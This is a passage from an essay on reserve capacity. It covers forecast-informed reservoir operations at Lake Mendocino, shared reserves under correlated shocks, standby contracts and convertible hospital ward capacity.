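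The Corps adopted the approach permanently in October 2025. The new manual lets operators fill up to 11,650 acre-feet, about a quarter of the winter flood space, when forecasts allow, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025). The other 36,450 acre-feet are the fixed part of the buffer and stay empty before a storm whatever the forecast.

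Between 2017 and March 2026, the lake gained about 54,500 acre-feet of water, according to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* by CW3E, a research centre that helped develop the scheme. In April 2026, the lake held 84,000 acre-feet and would have held less than 68,000 under the old rules, a local water official said in a report summarised by the Water Education Foundation. The coming winter may be a harder test. In September, Coryell (2026) reported in *UC climate scientist gives the skinny on Mendocino County’s winter* that forecasters expected the strongest El Niño on record, which makes a wet season more likely in the area.

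There will be pressure to raise the limit. A study described in Environmental News Network's *Study* estimates that operating reservoirs this way could be worth $100–200 million a year across California. Jasperse and colleagues proposed allowing more water into the flood space as forecasts improve and operators gain confidence in them. If the Corps judged that improvement by average accuracy, it could shrink the fixed part without knowing whether forecasts of record storms had improved. It would be safer to judge forecasts of the largest storms separately, although there are few such storms.

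### Cheaper kinds of slack

An organisation can share the fixed part of its buffer with others. Suppose ten regions each have a 1/50 chance per year of a shock that requires 300 extra units. If each prepares alone, they need 3,000 units in total. If the shocks are independent, a shared reserve of 600 is enough unless three or more regions are hit in the same year, which would happen about once in 1,200 years.

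The saving depends on that independence. If half of each region's risk comes from an event that hits all ten together, the shared reserve fails at least once a century, and when it does, it covers only a fifth of what the regions need. MISO could rely on imports during Winter Storm Uri because its neighbours had milder weather. In the European model of Grochowicz and colleagues, by contrast, a wind shortage strained the power system far beyond the area with unusual weather. Back-up plants ran across much of the continent, which would leave neighbours with little power to spare.

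Standby contracts are another option. A grid operator can pay a factory to stand ready to reduce its demand, and a hospital can pay a manufacturer to keep a production line available for masks. Let f be the yearly fee for one unit, and r the chance that the supplier delivers when the shock comes. The contract is better value than owning the unit if

f ÷ h < r

A contract that costs a fifth as much as owning the unit is therefore worthwhile if the supplier delivers more than 20% of the time. A supplier can easily do that when one customer has a local emergency, but it is much harder when every customer calls at once, especially if the supplier has promised the same capacity to several of them. Past deliveries in ordinary emergencies are weak evidence of r in a common shock, so a buyer should ask who else has a claim on the capacity and whether the supplier depends on the same fuel, roads or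 workers.

A hospital can also design ordinary wards that staff can convert to intensive care. Installing oxygen supplies and extra power in advance costs less than keeping intensive care beds empty, but the scarcest resource limits how many patients the ward can treat. A ward with room for 40 ventilated patients, 30 ventilators and enough trained nurses for 12 patients can treat only 12. Training nurses from other departments would add more capacity than buying ventilators. The hospital could borrow nurses from elsewhere after a fire or a train crash, but in a pandemic other hospitals need their own nurses, and many of the staff may be ill.

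Planners can therefore estimate the chance of common shocks separately, own enough buffer for those, and rely on sharing and contracts for local shocks. If V = 500h and a common shock is expected once a century, each organisation following the break-even rule would own enough buffer to cover 80% of such shocks. A hospital's buffer would include trained staff as well as equipment.
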